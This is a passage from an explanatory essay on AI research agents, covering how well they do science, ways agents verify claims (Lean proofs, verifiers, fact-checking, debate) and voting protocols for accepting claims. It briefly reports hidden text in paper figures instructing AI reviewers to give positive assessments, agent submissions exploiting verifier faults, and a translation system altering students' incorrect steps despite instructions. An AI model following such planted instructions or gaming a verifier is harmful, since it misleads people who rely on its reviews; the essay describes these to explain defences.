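The raters are a bigger problem because they saw only text, and the study's other tests showed that models judge research poorly from text alone. Their scores for claim calibration look especially doubtful. They put the agents two points ahead of human authors, though most of the agents' null abstracts claimed more than the evidence allowed. Human authors may overclaim even more, or the raters may have rewarded careful wording and missed the statistical error.

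Models may be no better at judging novelty. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) compares automated ratings of research ideas with scientists' ratings. The project invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints to rate ideas that language models had derived from their own papers, and 6,749 took part. Automated evaluators, including leading models, agreed only weakly with them. Telling a model to play a scientist, or letting it look up literature, helped little. Training a small model on the scientists' ratings helped much more, and it then agreed with the scientists about as well as human peer reviewers agree with each other.

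Human ratings are biased too. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and they valued an idea's chance of being true above its novelty. Evans also reports that no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that something makes no difference), while people propose them more freely. The agents on alphaXiv's server reported hundreds of null results, but most presumably came from failed attempts to show an effect.

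A comparison within one field shows a much larger gap in novelty than the Gemini ratings do. Continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, was the agents' most popular topic. The researchers compared the agents' 125 main studies of it with 166 human papers from leading conferences in 2025 and 2026. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies, and 76% proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents'. Most agents built a small testbed, diagnosed a problem in it and stopped there.

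This comparison is unfair to the agents. Conferences select papers partly for novelty, and the agents' studies had not been selected this way. The agents also had at most 12 weeks, and some had only a laptop. The comparison with matched preprints is fairer but relied on weaker judges, so the true gap probably lies between the two results.

Some of the agents' findings were still interesting. When a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate calculations in a cache and uses them as it generates its answer. One agent took the cache from a model trained with reinforcement learning and gave it to the version from before that training. The earlier version gained 86% of the improvement that the training had brought on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that AgentRxiv's laboratories also used. This suggests that much of the benefit came from how the trained model processed the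 question.

In another experiment, an agent deleted the part of a cache that first stored a fact and trained a small add-on to look for traces of the fact elsewhere. On artificial lists, the add-on recovered 83–94% of the deleted facts. This result would matter to anyone who assumes that deleting an entry removes the information.

机器之心 describes such findings as mostly incremental, though the researchers think a few could become papers. Some agents reached results similar to those that human researchers published later, for instance on how a model can fail when it learns from its own output. Those results were new when the agents posted them, but the overlap suggests that the agents were working on questions human researchers were about to study anyway.

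### Did the agents build on each other's work?

If agents in an exchange build on earlier results, citations should form long chains, with one study extending another that extended a third. On alphaXiv's server, the chains were no longer than those in a random baseline. The agents cited each other, but there is little sign that knowledge accumulated over the 12 weeks.

Twelve weeks is short, and the server had all 35 laboratories for only part of that time. Human papers rarely form long chains in three months either. But agents can finish a study in days, so the short time alone doesn't explain the result.

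In the researchers' controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring, which is the danger Zollman's model describes. Agents on EinsteinArena also kept refining one arrangement of spheres, but a verifier there could immediately show that a newcomer's arrangement was better. A preprint server has no such verifier, and an early leader may be ahead because of a flaw that nobody has found.

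Agents have done better when people chose the question and a laboratory had already measured the answers. In ClawInstitute's protein experiments, for example, agents refined their proposals from round to round. According to John, the researchers were still exploring how to test the agents' own hypotheses in real laboratories. ClawInstitute's Ada Fang said agents lack "taste", meaning a sense of what makes a good scientific question. The same group has since built AutoScientists to keep several lines of research going and preserve knowledge of failed ones (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026).

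Other platforms are trying stricter rules. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes ClawdLab, which restricts each agent to a role and specifies what evidence a task needs before it can pass. According to Torres (2026) in *No. 036*, MoltJournal makes agents earn the right to publish by reviewing others' work. Only results can show whether such rules lead to better research.

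### A conference with AI authors

A year before the alphaXiv study, a conference called Agents4Science (not the platform Agent4Science) tried a simpler arrangement. AI systems were the first authors and the reviewers, people could be co-authors, and human experts helped decide which papers to accept. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened to the 315 submissions.

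The organisers rejected 62 incomplete papers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 went to a human expert who hadn't seen the models' reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

The three reviewers had very different standards. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini's 4.23. On the 79 papers that people also graded, GPT-5's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.91 points and Claude's by 1.09, but Gemini's differed by 2.73, which is more than half the scale. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable ones. These disagreements are another reason to be cautious about the Gemini ratings in the alphaXiv study, though that study may have used better versions of the model.

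All three models had the same instructions, so a platform could change its acceptance rate a great deal just by changing the model. The models did catch some real errors, such as a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table, a contradiction that a careful reader can find without running anything.

No human expert graded the 174 complete papers that the models filtered out, so the number of good papers the models rejected, and therefore the conference's recall, is unknown.

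An automatic check found at least one suspicious reference in 56% of the submissions. It flagged references when a web search found no match, so some of them may be real but obscure. Even so, invented references are among the easiest errors to check for, and more than half of the authors had apparently not checked well enough.

Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this to suggest that better papers had more human input. The difference could be chance, since about seven of these papers were accepted and the overall acceptance rate would predict about eleven. Each paper's authors also estimated the AI's share of the work themselves. Papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage made up almost the same share of accepted papers (55.3%) as of all submissions (56.7%).

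A paper's acceptance also gives little information about the attempts that came before it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes how a team built six agents to carry out research from idea to manuscript and gave them four ideas. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth became an accepted paper, which passed review by both models and humans. The team disclosed the failures, but a less candid one could have reported only the success.

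### Research graded by the people who know the question best

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a stricter test than peer review, so they ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public, and gave each paper's central question to an agent. Members of the original teams then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

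One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data fall outside what a model for tabular data can handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for model fees, and further credit for experiments.

The graders rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had done all the engineering except for one software bug, which a person had to fix. They had repaired crashing servers, run hundreds of experiments and produced finished manuscripts. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

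Poor judgement caused most of the problems. Both agents began with ideas close to those of the human teams, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up on them too quickly. The persona agent had planned up to 48 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The second agent also made the mistake found in 68% of null abstracts. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

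Each agent could ask a separate agent to review its paper and could also send it to outside reviewing tools. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they didn't redesign the research. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool.

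The reviewers were apparently better than the authors, which suggests that an exchange might help by giving good criticism to an agent that can act on it. But the *Journal of Agent Research* exposed a gap in this evidence. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive. Testing whether the reviews can recognise quality would require good papers as well.

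Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were grading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach, as the scientists in the preprint survey did. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures were not due to one weak model. Developers have released considerably stronger models since, and the test is easy to repeat with any two unpublished papers whose authors are willing to grade the result.

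## How can agents check each other's claims?

Agents can check a claim in at least six ways. The referees of the *Journal of Agent Research* read the claims, which is the weakest way. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank methods of checking by how little a claim's author can influence the result. A proof checker rejects a wrong proof however persuasively it is written, but an agent can mislead a human expert or hide instructions in its text for a language model that reviews it. The methods below are in roughly the same order.

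| Method | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checking | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The formal statement may differ from the claim |
| Scoring by a verifier | The answer gets this score from this program | The program may have a fault or score the wrong thing |
| Rerunning code and data | The code and data give the reported numbers | The experiment may not support the conclusion |
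| Fact-checking against sources | The sources support the claim | The sources may be false or copied from each other |
| Structured debate | The agents agree after hearing each other | They may share a mistake, or some may have given in |
| Review by reading | The text looks sound to the reviewer | Anything the text doesn't reveal |

One piece of work often needs several of these checks. Ding and colleagues warn that people tend to trust the whole work because of its best-checked part. For example, a program can confirm that an equation predicts new data, but this doesn't show that the equation is a law of nature, because many other equations may predict the same data.

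### When a second check helps

Suppose agents post 1,000 claims, 300 of them true, and a checker accepts 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. It accepts 270 true claims and 140 false ones, so 66% of the accepted claims are true. The platform then sends those 410 claims to a second checker.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 270 | 140 | 66% |
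| Two independent checks | 243 | 28 | 90% |
| Two checks that share mistakes | 243 | 84 | 74% |

If the second checker is as good as the first and its mistakes are independent, it passes 20% of the 140 remaining false claims, and precision rises to 90%. But if the false claims that the first checker passed sound convincing to most models, the second might pass 60% of them, and precision would reach only 74%. That 60% pass rate corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the two checkers' errors on false claims. In both cases recall falls from 90% to 81%, because the second checker also rejects 27 true claims.

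A single better check can work almost as well as two independent ones. A checker that passed 90% of true claims and only 5% of false ones would reach a precision of 89% by itself. If a platform wants a second check, a different method is probably more independent than a different model. Good writing can help a false claim get past a reader, but it doesn't help when a program recomputes the claim's numbers.

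### Formal proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. OpenAI and Anthropic both use one called Lean, and checking a claim with it takes three steps:

1. Somebody translates the claim into Lean, along with any definitions it needs.
2. An agent writes a proof in Lean, using only the axioms, earlier steps and theorems from a library.
3. Lean checks every step. The proof passes only if it adds no axioms and leaves no gaps, which authors can mark with the word "sorry" while they work.

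If a proof passes Lean's check, the formal statement is true, whoever wrote the proof. Lean itself could have bugs, but they seem to be rare. A commenter on the Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) had heard from better-informed people that bugs appear only in examples built to trigger them, and that a statement mistranslated into Lean is a more likely problem. Another commenter replied that a swarm of agents might find such a bug and exploit it. That seems plausible, because agents' submissions exposed faults in EinsteinArena's verifiers.

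The main drawback of formal proofs is their length. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, 2026). AI can now write such proofs, but people still struggle to read them. Torres describes a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis by the mathematician Levent Alpöge that exists only in Lean. Other mathematicians have proposed a joint project to extract a version people can understand.

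### The gap between the formal statement and the claim

Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, but not whether the statement matches what its author meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus. Every continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, reaches a maximum there, which means the set contains a point x where f(x) is at least as large as f(y) for every y in the set. If someone translating the theorem into Lean swaps the order of "there is an x" and "for every y", the statement becomes that for every y there is some x where f(x) is at least as large as f(y). This is trivial, because x can be y itself. Lean would accept the proof, and anyone who saw only the result might think it had confirmed the theorem.

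Another faulty version leaves out the condition that the set is not empty. That statement is false, because an empty set has no point where the function is largest, so nobody could prove it in Lean. Proof checking therefore catches translations that turn a true claim into a false one, but not translations that weaken the claim.

Lean's conventions also mislead translators. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of open problems written in Lean, notes that subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Similarly, Lean gives the smallest number in an empty set as 0. Bastounis and colleagues use this convention to translate a meaningless definition into one that Lean accepts.

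Models often change the meaning of mathematics when they translate it into Lean. *Lean-GAP* (2026) reports that 60.7% of the valid Lean statements produced for the FormalMATH dataset failed a check of whether they kept the original meaning. *LeanSide* (2026) found a lower rate in a system that translates students' proofs step by step. Experts judged that it had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%).

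The system did worse on incorrect steps partly because it repaired them. For example, if a student multiplied matrices of incompatible sizes, Lean couldn't process the step, so the system revised it until Lean could. The system did this in 12 cases, although it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning. If an exchange used such a system, the translations would be least reliable for incorrect claims, which most need checking.

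Three cases from 2026 show how much the gap can matter. The first concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September OpenAI proved that their solutions can blow up in finite time, and it published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof partly differs from the paper's. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean theorem is weaker. The Lean proof also uses a different formula and argument for another bound.

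Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean confirms the theorem, and they don't say that the paper is wrong. The mismatch is harmless to an agent that only needs the theorem, but an agent that uses the four-derivative lemma in other work is relying on something Lean never checked.

For matrix multiplication, the gap affects the main result. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how fast the number of arithmetic steps grows with the size of the matrices, and an OpenAI paper of 24 November gives it as exactly 9/4. According to Torres, the paper's theorem covers calculations that may include division, but the Lean proof covers only those without it. Volker Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove division from many calculations of this kind, so the gap may be easy to close, but somebody still has to supply that step because Lean hasn't checked it.

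In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. This third case is the most worrying for exchanges because, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, Meta relied mainly on other AIs to check the meaning of the translations. Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, could not find one without a fatal error. Another user found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved only what Lean's main library already contained. Two users' judgements of individual books don't give an error rate for all 26, but they suggest that the translators and the checkers shared the same weaknesses.

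Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text. The result concerns the hardest texts anyone could construct, and people presumably face the same limit, so we can infer little from it about how well agents can translate ordinary papers.

A practical remedy is to have someone other than the prover settle the formal statement first. On the public leaderboard run by Lean, for example, reviewers examine each problem before accepting it, and a program then checks the solutions. Reviewing takes fairly little work, since a statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof.

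When the same model writes an argument and formalises it, a misunderstanding in the argument can carry over to the formal version. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the same model produced and then formalised the arguments for its August 2026 results. Readers may also trust a Lean proof before anyone has compared it with the claim. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that a proof extending his work was correct, partly because it supposedly had a Lean version, though he had not yet digested it.

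### Was the result already known?

A correct proof of a correctly translated statement may still add nothing new. At Christmas 2025 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, announced that an AI had solved Problem 333, a question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had published a solution in 1977.

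Mistaking a known result for a new one is common enough to distort any count of discoveries. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 Erdős conjectures that a database listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so about two-thirds of its answers were already in the literature. Leading mathematicians make the same mistake. Terence Tao solved Problem 987 and formalised the solution in Lean, unaware that Erdős had already solved it, according to *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a post on the Xena Project blog.

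Barreto and a friend had more success that January with Problem 728, a question about divisibility. GPT-5.2 Pro found the solution, another AI tool certified it, and nobody could find an earlier one. But *Formal Conjectures* cites Problem 728 as an example of a source text that contains an error or doesn't say what its author intended, so this apparently correct and new proof may have answered a question Erdős didn't mean to ask.

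To check whether a result is new, an agent has to search the literature, and current tools miss a lot. Torres reports a test by René Bekkers of 15 AI search tools on 48 known replication studies about charitable giving. The best tool found about a third of them, and all 15 together found half. Suppose half of the results that agents believe to be new are old. Removing a third of the old ones would raise the share of new results among the rest only from 50% to 60%. Finding one earlier proof may be easier than finding every study on a subject, so this example could be too pessimistic. But many developers don't appear to check at all. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only 38% came with any description of how they checked novelty.

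### Verifiers and rerun code

Once somebody has written a verifier, checking each answer takes almost no effort. Most of the work goes into writing the verifier and, as EinsteinArena's organisers found, repairing it. Each verifier has its own faults, so no single error rate applies to all of them. An agent can reduce the risk of a wrong result by writing a second verifier from scratch. After AlphaEvolve found a new formula for multiplying matrices, a user in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* wrote a short program that expanded the formula symbolically and confirmed that it equals the ordinary product. This is better than testing the formula on random matrices because the symbolic check covers every matrix.

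When a claim rests on an experiment, another agent can rerun the experiment with the same code, data and settings, including the seeds that fix any random choices, and compare the numbers. Many systems don't come with enough material to do this. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of 24 systems came with code, but only 38% came with the seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. A check can take a few seconds, if the agent only recomputes an average from saved output, or as many resources as the original experiment.

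Rerunning code also reproduces its mistakes. Torres cites an example from the political scientist Carlisle Rainey, in which a researcher wrote N(0, 2) for a normal distribution and meant the 2 as the variance. The statistics program Stan treats it as the standard deviation, which makes the variance 4. A rerun would match the published numbers. To find the error, an agent has to compare the code with the description, which Rainey thinks coding agents do better than human reviewers.

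Agents should check claims by repeating the original analysis and by trying different ones. In the 936-agent study, audits reproduced every claim they tested, but many of the referees' criticisms overturned a paper's main conclusion when someone tested them with new analyses.

### Fact-checking against sources

Many claims have no proof or code behind them, so an agent has to compare them with what others have written. A typical system works in four steps:

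1. It splits the text into separate claims.
2. It searches for evidence on each claim.
3. It compares each claim with the evidence.
4. It gives a verdict, such as "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough evidence".

A system that stops checking after two sources can approve a false claim. For example, the sentence "Agents on EinsteinArena raised the kissing number record in 11 dimensions from 593 to 604" contains three claims: that the old record was 593, that the new one is 604, and that agents on the platform made the whole improvement. A search would quickly support the first two. It would also find support for the third in Together AI's announcement and in a talk by one of the platform's creators. But the research paper shows that agents on the platform raised the record to 594, and the organisers' own agents raised it from there to 604.

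*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) tries to prevent this by giving agents the methods of human fact-checkers. The agents rank sources in four tiers of reliability, test whether sources are independent, and must look for evidence against the claim before they decide. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a stricter way of weighing evidence. Sources with a common origin count once, so the announcement and the talk might count as one source. The system accepts a contradiction only if two models find it separately.

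Even so, checkers often make mistakes. *GauntletScore* tested its system on a public benchmark that supplies the relevant document, so the checker only has to decide whether the document supports the claim. The system scored 79.5, matching the best published result. The score averages accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The checker in the example of 1,000 claims is slightly better, with an average accuracy of 85% on true and false claims. The most important figure for a shared record is the false support rate, which *EAVer* (2026) defines as the share of unsupported claims that a checker passes.

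The evidence needed to check a claim can be easy or very hard to find. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) used questions whose evidence was easy to find, and a single search found all of it for 226 of 228 claims. More elaborate searches needed two to nine times as many model calls and didn't improve accuracy, because the remaining errors came from judging the evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), by contrast, replacing the evidence the systems had found with the correct evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. On a set of climate claims, the systems did worse with the evidence they had found than with none. An owner should therefore find out which step is failing before adding more searches.

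None of these improvements helps much if the sources are false. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested agents on an invented internet, where they couldn't rely on memory, and put misleading articles among the search results. The agents often failed to compare conflicting sources, although a test with people confirmed that the articles contained enough clues. Programs that look for suspicious writing don't solve this because, as *ToE* (2026) explains, a false report can read exactly like real news, for example one saying that Apple's Tim Cook has become chief executive of OpenAI.

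Counting sources is not a reliable way to check a claim. *Attacks by Content* (2025) points out that false documents from different sources often cluster together. On an exchange, ten agents can repeat one mistaken post within minutes, and a fact-checker may count them as ten sources. It can count them as one only if the posts record where the claim came from. Old fact-checks are more useful, since misleading claims tend to recur. An exchange could store its verdicts and reuse them with little effort, but it would also reuse the wrong ones.

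*Co-Sight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the amount of checking by examining only the steps on which agents disagree. It treats a step as verified once enough agents have reached the same result. This is risky because the agents are copies of one model that differ only in how random their output is. In Kohli's test, nine different models were wrong 9% of the time when they all agreed, and copies of one model probably share even more mistakes.

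### Debate

In a structured debate, several agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. After one or more rounds, they vote. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three copies of ChatGPT and reported large gains over both a single copy and a vote without debate. However, the comparison gave debate an advantage, because the debaters answered at least twice and the voters apparently only once.

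Later researchers separated the effect of discussion from that of voting. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven tests, and compared a vote before discussion with votes after it. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) used 23 open models to compare three agents debating for three rounds with a vote among nine separate answers, so that both methods produced the same number of answers. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the best results of each method within similar computing budgets.

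| Study | Test | One agent | Voting | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Arithmetic | 67% | 69% | 82% |
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen model | Average of seven tests | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama model | Average of seven tests | 62% | 72% | 70% |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Average of four tests | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | 64.3% | 68.7% | 70.0% |

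Choi and colleagues' debate figures come from the best of several formats. Together, the later studies suggest that debate is more accurate than one agent but about as accurate as voting, which uses fewer tokens (the units of text that models process). In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens because agents have to reread the discussion. In Wunderlich and colleagues' study, debate produced 13 more correct answers out of 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

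Choi and colleagues explain mathematically why discussion might not help. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of weights on the possible answers, and each answer it reads adds 1 to the matching weight. Suppose an agent has weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it believes the right answer with a probability of 60%. It then reads the answer of another agent with the same belief. There is a 60% chance that this answer is right, which raises its belief to 4/6, or 67%, and a 40% chance that it is wrong, which lowers its belief to 3/6, or 50%. On average,

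0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

so its belief in the right answer is expected to stay exactly where it was. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

The weakness of this argument is that the agents in the model only count answers. The model leaves out the reason people hope debate will work, which is that a good argument should persuade more than a bad one. Choi and colleagues found that debate did improve when they gave right answers more influence, but agents in an exchange without an answer key would need some other way to recognise right answers.

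Real debates correct some mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues found that agents changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong, and that teams of different models overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. But these mixed teams scored about one point lower than a vote among the same models, because voting benefited at least as much from the extra answers.

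Debate can also make agents conform. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which copies of a mid-sized model were right 58.6% of the time after debating, compared with 63.0% when each reviewed its own work separately. Debating also took three times as many tokens.

Agents can also disagree openly without reconsidering their views. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had small groups of models discuss 50 questions of opinion. They strongly agreed with each other in 71–96% of replies when told to be friendly, but in only 10–19% when told to be hostile. Either way, 92–97% of their final answers were the same as their first ones. Opinion questions have no right answer, so keeping the same view wasn't a mistake. Still, the result means that a platform can't judge how well agents have tested a claim by how much they argued about it.

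Almost all of these experiments gave every agent the same information. Qian cites work by Kenton and colleagues, who found that debate worked better than direct questioning when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. Agents on an open exchange often have different data and tools, so debate may be more useful there than in these experiments, if agents share their evidence as well as their opinions.

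### Review by reading

Some reviewers only read the text, perhaps with a list of criteria, and return objections and a score. Such a review costs only a few cents, but the referees at the *Journal of Agent Research* objected to corrected drafts almost as often as to flawed ones.

Giving one agent the job of reviewer doesn't make it independent. Torres describes a protein design competition in which one team used separate agents to coordinate, carry out and review its work. The reviewer helped, but it missed some errors because it shared the other agents' assumptions. Ding and colleagues say that models used as judges favour their own answers and are influenced by answer order and length.

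Repeated reading can still be useful if a stronger check follows it. Liam Price, who worked with Barreto on the Erdős problems, gives each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot and repeats this until the solution seems to work. Price can't verify the result himself, so mathematicians then check it. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that many people skip this last step and post 100-to-200-page papers that an AI has written and checked and no human will ever read.

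Authors can also hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Torres reports that the researcher Nick Brown found hidden text in the figures of published papers that told AI reviewers to give a positive assessment. A second AI reviewer offers little protection, since it may follow the same instructions. A program that recomputes the paper's results would be unaffected.

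## How can a community of agents decide what to accept?

When several agents check a claim, they often reach different verdicts. One reruns the code and gets the reported numbers, another thinks the comparison was unfair, and a third reads the paper and finds nothing wrong. The platform has to turn these verdicts into a single status for the claim, such as accepted or disputed. Deciding by majority vote can produce contradictory results when claims depend on each other.

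### When majorities contradict themselves

The standard example comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
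| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majorities hold that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, yet also that he isn't liable. Majorities of an agent's reviewers could likewise accept "the test data were clean" and "the comparison was fair" but reject "the result holds". A later agent would then find all three verdicts in the record.

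Philip Pettit generalised the judges' puzzle as the "discursive dilemma", and Christian List and Pettit then turned it into a theorem (Mongin 2018, *Judgment Aggregation*). In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, they consider any rule that works for whatever consistent judgements the members hold, counts every member equally, and decides each claim in the same way, using only the votes on that claim. If the group must judge two claims and also whether both are true, every such rule will sometimes leave it with gaps or contradictions.

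Each way out gives up one of these conditions. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) limits which judgements the members may hold. Majority voting gives consistent results if the members can stand in a line so that, on every claim, all who accept it are on one side and all who reject it are on the other. The three judges can't line up this way because each is alone on one of the three questions, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line, and it has only two ends.

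A simpler remedy is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results. This accepts more true conclusions than a direct vote on the conclusion, but also more false ones. Suppose three reviewers judge each premise independently, and each is right 70% of the time. If both premises are true, voting on the premises accepts the conclusion 61% of the time, compared with 49% for a direct vote. If only one premise is true, voting on the premises wrongly accepts the conclusion 17% of the time, compared with 11% for a direct vote.

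### A full protocol for accepting claims

Johnson cites the discursive dilemma as a reason for agents to discuss a claim before they vote on it. The protocol in *Deliberative Curation* covers the whole life of a piece of text that an agent proposes for a shared knowledge base.

An item starts as "proposed", may go "under review", and becomes "active" once the community accepts it. If a trusted agent challenges an active item, it becomes "disputed" until a new panel reviews it. An item ends as "superseded" if a better version replaces it, or as "retracted" if the community rejects or withdraws it. An item that waits too long for a decision is also retracted, but its author can try again with new evidence. Only the platform's software can change an item's state.

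There are three routes to acceptance, and an item moves to the next one only if the previous one fails to settle it:

1. **No objection.** The platform notifies agents that follow the topic. If no established agent objects within a set time, for example three hours, the item becomes active.
2. **Formal vote.** After an objection, or if the topic is sensitive, reviewers may discuss the item for a limited time. They then vote for it, against it or neutrally, and give a reason from a fixed list, such as "well-sourced" or "redundant". Nobody sees the votes until voting closes.
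3. **Arbitration.** If the vote is close, a trusted agent or panel decides. The arbiters judge whether the process was fair, not whether the item is true. If agents contest that decision too, the item goes to a human administrator.

Acceptance by silence resembles Wikipedia, where most edits stand unless somebody challenges them. Agents that approve everything do no harm under this rule, because it doesn't count approvals. But silence is evidence that an item is correct only if somebody has checked it. Suppose 20 agents are notified of an item that contains an error. Each has a 10% chance of reading it closely and, if it does, a 50% chance of spotting the error. The chance that nobody objects is then 36%. With 100 agents it falls below 1%, provided that they don't all tend to miss the same error. On Moltbook, where agents almost never objected, this rule would have accepted nearly every post.

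The rule for votes with too few participants also needs care. Johnson's options include treating missing votes as a lack of objection. An item could then become active after an agent had objected to it, just because no other agent took part.

To keep votes hidden, the platform can withhold them, or reviewers can use a "commit-reveal" scheme. Each reviewer combines its vote with a secret random number, scrambles the two with a standard function, and publishes the result. When voting closes, the reviewer reveals the vote and the number, and anybody can check that they produce the published result. Without the random number, an onlooker could work out the vote by scrambling each of the few possible votes and comparing the results.

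Discussion before the vote partly undoes this secrecy, since an agent that argues for an item has largely revealed its vote. Johnson suggests that reviewers form their own assessments before they see each other's arguments. A platform could go further and collect one sealed vote before the discussion and another after it, which would also show whether the discussion changed any votes.

### Reputation and the weighted vote

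Reviewers with better records get more weight. An agent's reputation is

r = a/(a + b)

where a counts good outcomes and b counts bad ones. Both start at 1, so a new agent has a reputation of 0.5. After 8 good and 2 bad outcomes, a is 9 and b is 3, and the reputation is 9/12, or 0.75. The starting values keep short records from looking too impressive, since an agent with one success and no failures has only 2/3.

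If an agent stops participating, both counts shrink at the same rate. Its reputation stays the same but rests on less evidence, so the next outcome will change it more. In the simulation, the counts lost 1% per round. After 100 idle rounds, the agent with counts of 9 and 3 would have about 3.3 and 1.1, and another bad outcome would lower its reputation to 0.61, compared with 0.69 if it had never been idle.

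The voting weight combines this reputation score with a second score, EigenTrust, which depends on who trusts the agent and how trusted they are. Search engines similarly rank a page by the pages that link to it. In Johnson's formula, the second score may hardly matter, because EigenTrust scores add up to 1 across the community. Among 100 agents the average is 0.01, while reputations start at 0.5. A platform would have to rescale the EigenTrust scores for them to affect the voting weight much.

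To decide on an item, the software adds the weights of the reviewers who approve and subtracts the weights of those who reject. In the simulation, a total of 0.6 or more made the item active, a total of −0.3 or less retracted it, and anything in between left it undecided. For example, if two reviewers with weight 0.75 each approve and three with weight 0.4 each reject, the total is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. The protocol sends this item to arbitration, whereas a simple majority vote would have rejected it.

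These fixed thresholds suit small panels. With five reviewers of weight 0.5, a three-to-two majority gives a net weight of 0.5, which isn't enough. With 1,001 such reviewers, a vote of 502 to 499 gives 1.5 and passes easily, even though the community is almost evenly divided. An exchange with thousands of agents should probably set the threshold as a share of the total weight.

Weighting votes doesn't resolve the discursive dilemma either. The three judges' group verdicts would still contradict each other under any weights, unless one judge had at least half of the total. Because agents vote on items one at a time, the protocol has no step that catches such contradictions and relies on discussion or a later dispute to remove them.

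### What the simulation found

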